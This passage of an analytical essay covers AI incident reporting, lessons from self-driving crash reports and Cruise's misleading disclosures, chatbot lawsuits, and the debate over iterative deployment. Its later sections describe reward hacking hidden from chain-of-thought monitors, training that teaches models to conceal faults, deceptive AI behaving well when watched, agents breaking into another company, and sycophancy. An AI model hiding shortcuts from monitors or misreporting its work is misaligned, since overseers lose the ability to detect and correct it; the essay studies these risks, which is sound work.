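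Arnold and Llerena would require a basic report for any event that reveals unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities or a serious security failure, even if nobody was hurt and the model was unreleased. They would also let regulators update the definition and demand more details. This seems right for short reports, since a paragraph about a near miss takes a company little effort to write.

### Gaps in the records

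Even a well-run reporting office needs a clear definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compared the existing schemes and found that they differ on basic points, such as whether to include near misses or require actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a model that gives a thousand people the same dangerous advice has caused one incident or a thousand.

The reporting forms also have gaps. The European Commission's draft template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't specify whether this is the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the Grok case, those dates would be months apart. Its questions about who was affected focus on users, which could leave out the bystanders who most need an outside channel. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a longer form that includes questions about children and other groups.

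Sidhu and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to disagreement about what reports are for. A report meant only to alert a regulator can be two sentences long, while one meant to explain the cause needs logs, design decisions and records of who approved what. Companies may not have kept these, and the memory systems of AI agents often do not support a later investigation. The European approach requires little information at first and an explanation of the cause in a final report, which is sensible if someone follows up.

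Researchers who want a broader picture use public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which scans reputable news media. Both depend heavily on what becomes public, so their counts partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. For example, if newspapers cover 30 of 100 cases of people harmed by a chatbot and 10 of 1,000 cases of people harmed by benefits software, a database that relies on this coverage will show three times as many incidents for the chatbot, although the software harmed ten times as many people.

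The databases also do not record how often people used each system without harm, so a rising count could mean more dangerous products, more users or more reporters covering the subject. This makes them a poor basis for comparing companies or judging whether AI is getting safer. They are still good for establishing that a type of failure has happened before, and a developer can check them before launching something similar.

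### What crash reports can do

Self-driving cars have the best-developed reporting system. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian, within one day of learning of them. Companies report crashes without having to decide whether the software was at fault. A crash counts as involving driver assistance if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

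This avoids the circular problem in SB 53, because staff can establish that an airbag opened without knowing why. It also produced information quickly. In June 2022 NHTSA published nearly 400 driver-assistance crashes from about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. It warned against using the figures to rank companies, because raw counts make a company that detects more of its crashes look worse. Tesla's cars automatically sent back crash data that other makers might never receive from theirs, and Tesla also had more such cars on the road.

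### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. It then followed the rule of thumb of pulling over after a collision, which is usually sensible because it keeps a damaged car from blocking traffic. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, they would have needed to drive 30 million miles without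 such a crash to rule out even a rate of one in 10 million miles with 95% confidence.

Cruise then failed to give regulators a clear account. In meetings the next day, staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had interfered with it in some meetings. The firm also found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

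California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video at the first meeting. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise halted driverless trips nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

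The penalties followed in 2024, when a California regulator fined Cruise $112,500, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. They totaled about $2.1 million. Losing its permits did far more damage to Cruise, on which General Motors had spent billions. The chief executive resigned within weeks of that loss, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

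Cruise was dishonest despite mandatory reporting, but the requirement gave federal prosecutors a specific document that they could show to be false. The suspension also depended on two agencies comparing what they knew. Arnold and Llerena criticise some of the new state AI laws for restricting that kind of sharing. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

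### Later findings and a weaker order

Regulators have continued to open investigations in response to crash reports. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars in 2025 after a federal investigation into collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A few reports can therefore be enough to start an investigation if they share an unusual feature and somebody reads them together.

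The reports also help companies with good safety records. Researchers at Waymo used them to compare its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, and found that the cars had far fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo had an interest in the result, but outsiders could check the crashes it counted.

The system still depends on companies to file properly. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection. It also asks the regulator to withhold most of its crash descriptions as confidential. Crash reports do not cover dangers that have not yet caused a crash. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its school buses, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed them while they were stopped. Waymo recalled its software after federal investigators took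 up the issue.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car was towed, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the damage exceeds $1,000. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since few of these investigations depended on getting a report within a day. Dropping reports of minor crashes is riskier because those crashes can be early signs of a worse fault.

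### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath, which few reporting laws do. In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first major lawsuit over a death blamed on a chatbot. She sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself that February. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship. She also sued Google, which had close business ties to Character.AI.

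Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the claims. Google maintained that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, but did not decide whether the companies were liable. In January 2026, before a jury had heard the claims, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms.

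The settlement came 23 months after the boy's death. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This suggests that a lawsuit can influence a company before a court decides the case, although Character.AI was also under pressure from regulators and the press.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, it denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that the chatbot had more than 100 times directed him to seek help. It also pointed to his suicidal thoughts from before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a child for using ChatGPT in the way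 it was designed to work.

California has since grouped many of the cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so that courts need not settle the same issues separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four suits on 14 October, in addition to the dozen it had already filed. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old.

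One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

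On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. They also treat the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

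Texas sued OpenAI later that month, alleging that the company misled consumers and had inadequate age checks and parental controls. Texas wants to bar minors from ChatGPT. OpenAI defends its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

No court appears to have found a chatbot's maker liable for a user's death or injury by early December 2026. Stan reports that courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defence. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill. The clearest finding so far is against a business that used a chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion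 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Court cases move too slowly to limit the harm from any one model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten months after Raine's death, and his parents' case still had no verdict ten months after that. But a judgment could still make every developer expect to pay for this kind of harm.

### Whether regulators would drown in reports

Some critics reasonably worry that broad reporting duties would produce more trivia than anyone can read. Each week, roughly 1.2 million OpenAI users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI had to report each of these users, a full-time official who spent half an hour on each report could read about 3,000 a year.

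A developer could submit weekly totals for common events, a short notice for unusual ones, and a full account of any death, so that nobody would need to read every report individually. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic reports for most events and urgent ones only for the most severe. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System already sort roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others, and issue alerts about the serious hazards. Sidhu and colleagues mention harms that look insignificant individually but are severe in total, which a regulator would miss if it accepted only serious cases.

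For now, American AI regulators seem much more likely to receive too little information than too much. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

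### Whether liability teaches companies to hide

The other main objection is that companies will investigate less and write less down if their records can be used against them. Arnold and Llerena identify a version of this problem in reporting laws. If a developer must submit only the risk assessments it has chosen to carry out, it can avoid the duty by doing fewer or weaker ones. They propose requiring all developers to meet a minimum standard of assessment.

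A rough calculation shows when hiding pays. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D in lost business and lawsuits. If it hides the incident, it will be found out with probability q, and will then pay D plus a penalty P. Disclosure is cheaper when

q(D + P) > D, or P > D(1 − q)/q

If D, the cost of disclosure, is $50 million and the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 98%. Fines like Cruise's, about $2.1 million, would have lowered that threshold only slightly, but the loss of its permits would have lowered it far more.

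Regulators can also lower D. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names from the reports. An AI law could offer companies similar protection for near misses while still requiring them to compensate people they injure, because that liability is their main reason to prevent injuries.

Raising q may be the easiest improvement. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and any of them could have told a regulator. SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act does not.

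## When feedback comes too late, and the dispute over iterative deployment

Companies, regulators and courts mostly react to harm that somebody has already noticed, and sometimes that is too late to prevent more. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive systems and correcting them. Its critics believe the worst dangers of advanced AI will leave no time to prevent further harm. Its defenders believe most dangers will leave time, and that people would be less prepared for them if companies withheld their systems.

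### Harms that fast correction cannot contain

Leaded petrol did its damage too slowly for a test to detect. American companies began selling it in 1923 because a lead additive made engines run more smoothly. Car exhausts spread the lead, which damages children's brains even at doses too small to make them visibly ill. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in *PNAS* in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

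*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), an influential essay on AI safety, points out that only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the problem. People could still have foreseen it. Doctors knew that lead was a poison, several refinery workers died from the additive in 1924, and the physician Alice Hamilton warned against it the next year. But it took half a century to gather proof strong enough to outweigh the commercial case.

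If a product gains n users a day and its harm takes T days to show in the first of them, n × T people will have started using it before anyone can see a problem, however quickly the company then responds. With 100,000 new users a day and a delay of two years, that is 73 million people. A staged rollout would keep the number low only if it stayed small for the whole two years. Chatbots, for example, might slowly harm children's thinking or friendships. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet have studied an adult who grew up with it.

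People can also miss a harm because they never think to check for it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentioned that it could. The American health-care software was a milder, real case. For years, nobody with access to the data checked whether it ranked equally sick patients equally.

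Other harms stay hidden because the system looks good whenever somebody checks it. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. By the time American regulators exposed the deception in 2015, about 11 million cars contained the software. More official tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers found by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers hid the fault on purpose, but training might produce a similar effect in an AI system without anybody intending it.

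Finally, some releases are irreversible. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A company can roll back a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. People who have the weights can also change the model. Later that year, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, one of Meta's next models, for less than $200. The response time for such a release has no limit, because any harm continues until people stop using the model.

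Publishing weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study a model in ways its maker might not allow. Feedback can still be useful after an irreversible harm such as a death, because a company that learns from it can protect the next person, but it is no use when the first failure is already too large to accept.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth argues in four steps from the ordinary success of trial and error to a conclusion about where people should look for danger.

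1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it, and this usually works.
2. If the same method works for making AI safe, humanity will probably survive advanced AI, because people will see problems in time to fix them, or at least to avoid making them worse.
3. So if AI does kill everyone, the likely reason is that the method failed.
4. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore concentrate on the situations in which it fails.

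The third step can be true even if trial and error is likely to work. Suppose it has a 90% chance of working, and the probability of extinction is 1% if it works and 50% if it fails. The total risk is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%, and about 85% of that comes from the unlikely case that it fails. The argument so far gives no reason to think failure is likely. Wentworth's essay gives reasons separately, in a list of ways the method could fail.

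AI safety researchers were already familiar with two of these. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that its developers have to get the design right the first time, or an AI might behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth considers other failures more robust because they require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive AI.

One risk is that developers train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others, so customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect. It rewards the model when raters notice no faults, even if the faults are there and the raters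 overlook them. This applies even to a weak model with no intention of deceiving anyone.

Suppose a model has 100 faults and testers can see 80 of them (the numbers are invented). Training appears to fix 60 of those, but it fixes only 45 and teaches the model to hide the other 15.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that testers can see | 80 | 20 |
| Hidden faults | 20 | 35 |
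| All faults | 100 | 55 |

Testers see a 75% improvement, but the real improvement is 45%. Hidden faults now make up 64% of the total, up from 20%, so the next round of testing will find a smaller share of the faults.

People may also not know enough to recognise a danger when somebody points it out. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns him that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. Asking an AI which dangers to look for therefore works best for people who already have reason to trust the AI. Choosing human experts is also difficult for people who know too little to judge their advice.

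Wentworth takes the last failure, a form of Goodhart's law, from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count. This method doesn't work for learning how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Wentworth believes much of AI safety is like this, because people do not yet know exactly what they want from an AI.

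### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google has published a rare measurement of training that hides a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, which developers monitor for misbehaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

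Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words and phrases associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

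If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% fall in telltale words, so the model may also have used fewer of those words when it did mention a shortcut, though all these measures are rough. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

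This supports Wentworth's account of how training can hide a fault, but it doesn't confirm the claim about human approval. Google penalised what the model wrote about its shortcuts, whereas RLHF normally rewards the answers. In a similar run with ordinary training, where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. These are single runs of a small experiment, and another model might respond differently.

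Google uses the result to explain why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding this takes some care. Anthropic has done it by accident more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Redwood warns that such accidents could lead developers to overlook deliberate misbehaviour or take it for an honest mistake. It does not treat these accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company did not rely much on written reasoning when arguing that its models were safe.

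### Replies to Wentworth

Critics object that Wentworth offers a false choice between a method that works and one that fails. Training on human approval fixes some faults and hides others, as in the table above, and the faults it fixes still count. Safety may be a matter of degree, with advanced AI needing to reach some level of reliability. In that case, this training helps for a while and then stops helping. The four steps do not settle whether it helps enough, which depends on how high the required level is.

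A defender of Wentworth can answer that companies will fix the obvious faults anyway, because customers complain about them. Extra research on the same methods would then matter only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short of what was needed, which would be quite a coincidence. This is a reasonable argument about how a researcher should spend the next year, but it is less helpful for deciding whether companies should release their systems. That depends on how safe the systems are in total, regardless of who made them safe.

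Developers can also search for hidden faults. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a model that reads another model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than one that sees only its actions and answers, even when the monitor is the weaker of the two. Google discovered that its model had become quieter because the company also examined the model's solutions, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. A second measurement may reveal a fault that the first one misses, as long as training has not put pressure on both.

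This depends on models continuing to reason in words people can read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. As a model does more of its reasoning this way, a monitor can learn less from the text.

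Max Harms, a researcher and novelist, gives the most careful reply in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He agrees that trying to build a superintelligence by gradual correction would be reckless and would probably fail. He disputes only the claim that anyone can know in advance that it must fail. He imagines a system called Yunna, equivalent to about a thousand very clever people working together quickly. Her developers have trained her, imperfectly, to be corrigible, which means accepting correction and letting people shut her down. They control how many copies of her run, read her thoughts, study her internal workings and set traps to see how she behaves when she believes nobody is watching.

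Harms groups Wentworth's dangers into three and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what the developers really want. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He calls this thinking out loud, and the answer depends heavily on his guesses. If each risk is ten percentage points lower, the chance of success rises to about 20%, and if each is ten points higher, it falls to about 5%. The same careful habits may also protect against all three dangers, in which case the chance of success could be as high as 30%, the chance of avoiding just the worst one. Few people would go ahead at any of these odds, although success would still be possible.

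In a discussion below the essay, Wentworth objects that Harms assumes too much about what training does inside the model. Training can reward Yunna for *reporting* that she has searched her own mind for bad intentions, but it cannot directly reward the search, and a convincing report may be easier to produce. Harms compares her to a student who keeps passing algebra tests. Any single test could be misleading, but after harder questions, essays and a search for cheating devices, a teacher has good reason to believe the student knows algebra.

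This dispute rests partly on a disagreement about indirect evidence. Wentworth believes that people who measure one thing to learn about another usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the measurement. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update fits this view, since OpenAI would have made a better decision without it. But the view goes too far as general advice, because OpenAI's replayed conversations are also indirect evidence, and they correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour. Developers could check those predictions against real use a few weeks later, but nobody can yet run a similar check on predictions about the intentions of a system more capable than its makers.

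### The case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI set out its reasons in a March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers should treat even weak systems with great caution as practice for AGI. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now seems harmless, for about nine months. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of gradually improving systems. If that is right, developers can learn most about making the next system safe by seeing how people use the current one, and society has time to adapt between steps.

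Evidence from real use supports part of the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI did not foresee how many people would ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it probably could not have measured this without releasing the product. Some of the best tests also depend on earlier releases because they replay real conversations.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because they think such policies concentrate power and can be defeated by a single leak or determined competitor. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures, whatever their source. For example,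 a model asked to write a marketing email often cannot detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider that sees thousands of suspicious messages can block them.

Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which model will fail, but it works less well against a harm that appears before the defences are in place. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also offers little protection from a developer's own unreleased system, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

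Withholding a useful system can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves modelled when to allow driverless cars on American roads. In most of the scenarios they considered, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a personal reason to care about such delays. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

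If a system would save B lives a year, delaying it by t years means B × t people die whom it would have saved, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra testing prevents more expected deaths than that. Suppose a medical system would save 1,000 lives a year and its developer wants another six months for testing, during which the system would have saved 500 people. If the worst plausible failure would kill 1,000 people, the delay is worthwhile only if testing lowers the probability of that failure by more than 50 percentage points. If the worst failure would kill 1 million people, lowering its probability by just over 0.05 percentage points is enough. Most people who argue about delay disagree about the size and likelihood of the worst case, and nobody has good data on either.

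### The case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for assessing dangerous abilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports. He objects that a company that improves its safeguards in response to problems must have the problems first. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as systems become more capable, and he cites the Hugging Face break-in.

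Both sides could agree with that description and still disagree about the result. Suppose a company learns enough from each generation of models to multiply the probability of a serious failure in the next by s, which is less than 1, while greater capability multiplies the damage from such a failure by g. Expected harm is then multiplied by s × g each generation, so trial and error makes the world safer only if s × g is less than 1. If the company halves the probability each time but the damage triples, expected harm grows by 50% per generation and is about 7.6 times as high after five. If the probability halves but the damage grows by only 50%, expected harm falls to about a quarter of its original level after five generations.

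OpenAI's record gives Robinson some support. In April 2025 its best-known failure was a chatbot that flattered people, and 15 months later it was a group of agents that broke into another company. But two incidents do not establish a trend, and the flattering chatbot may well have hurt more people.

Robinson wants AI companies to put safety expertise and research before developing more capable systems, and to use safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The comparison needs care because aviation also learned from its failures. After investigators traced two 1954 crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, to metal fatigue, manufacturers built later aircraft differently. But manufacturers must now show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and independent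 investigators study what goes wrong. AI companies could adopt independent investigation fairly quickly. Proving safety before use is much harder, since nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a language model, and a government that insisted on one today would in effect stop development.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions a release that OpenAI delayed over safety concerns, and the company paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that OpenAI will slow down once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that the company waits for that to happen first.

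### Waiting periods and limited releases

Amodei takes a position between these two. In September 2026 he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

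The most novel proposal, suggested by Amodei, is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei calls the rule a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The rule would restrict the company's own use of the model, which an ordinary staged rollout to customers does not do.

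The wait would give testers time to find a fault before the model could pass it on to a successor. If testers again need 60 days on average to discover a particular danger, they would miss it 37% of the time with a 60-day wait and 22% of the time with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days, in which they would miss it 79% of the time.

Forecasters who have modelled the proposal expect it to delay AI progress modestly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait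 by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from versions of a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

Amodei had hoped in September that a slower pace might gain "an extra year or two". On these estimates, the waiting period would gain much less than that without other limits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day version, comparing AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers only to slow down slightly.

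Lifland likes the waiting period but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, above all with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

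Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough to make the risks of much more capable systems very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. He also supports Amodei's view that companies that comply with a new law should still be liable for the harm they cause through carelessness.

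Another compromise is to release a model first to the users who can help most. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected teams that defend computer networks, according to 智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google planned to use their feedback to improve its safeguards before releasing the model to developers, businesses and the public. This approach gives defenders a head start on attackers, and any early failures happen among experts who are likely to recognise them. However, these users are unlikely to reveal how the model affects lonely teenagers.

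### The facts in dispute

Almost everyone in this dispute wants companies to learn from failures and would keep some systems from the public. They disagree mainly about a few facts and about how much risk to accept while those facts remain uncertain.

The first question is whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst failure will probably be only slightly worse, and people will get some warning. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on this. That case is weaker if AI takes over AI research, because several generations of models could then appear faster than people can study any of them. Amodei's waiting period is meant to leave enough time between generations for that study.

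People also disagree about whether faults will stay visible as developers train them away. This is easier to investigate than most of the dispute, because a developer can deliberately give a model a known fault, train the model in the usual way, and measure how often monitors still detect the fault. If the detection rate holds up across many faults and larger models, Wentworth's worry about hidden problems becomes less pressing. If it falls while the fault remains, as in Google's accident, good test results should count for less.

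Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to make much more capable systems safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects it to take many years, which he says is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a slowdown by one country would not be enough. They disagree about a pause partly because they disagree about how hard the research is, and partly because they disagree about whether China would accept a deal. Governments will find out whether China would accept only if they try to negotiate.
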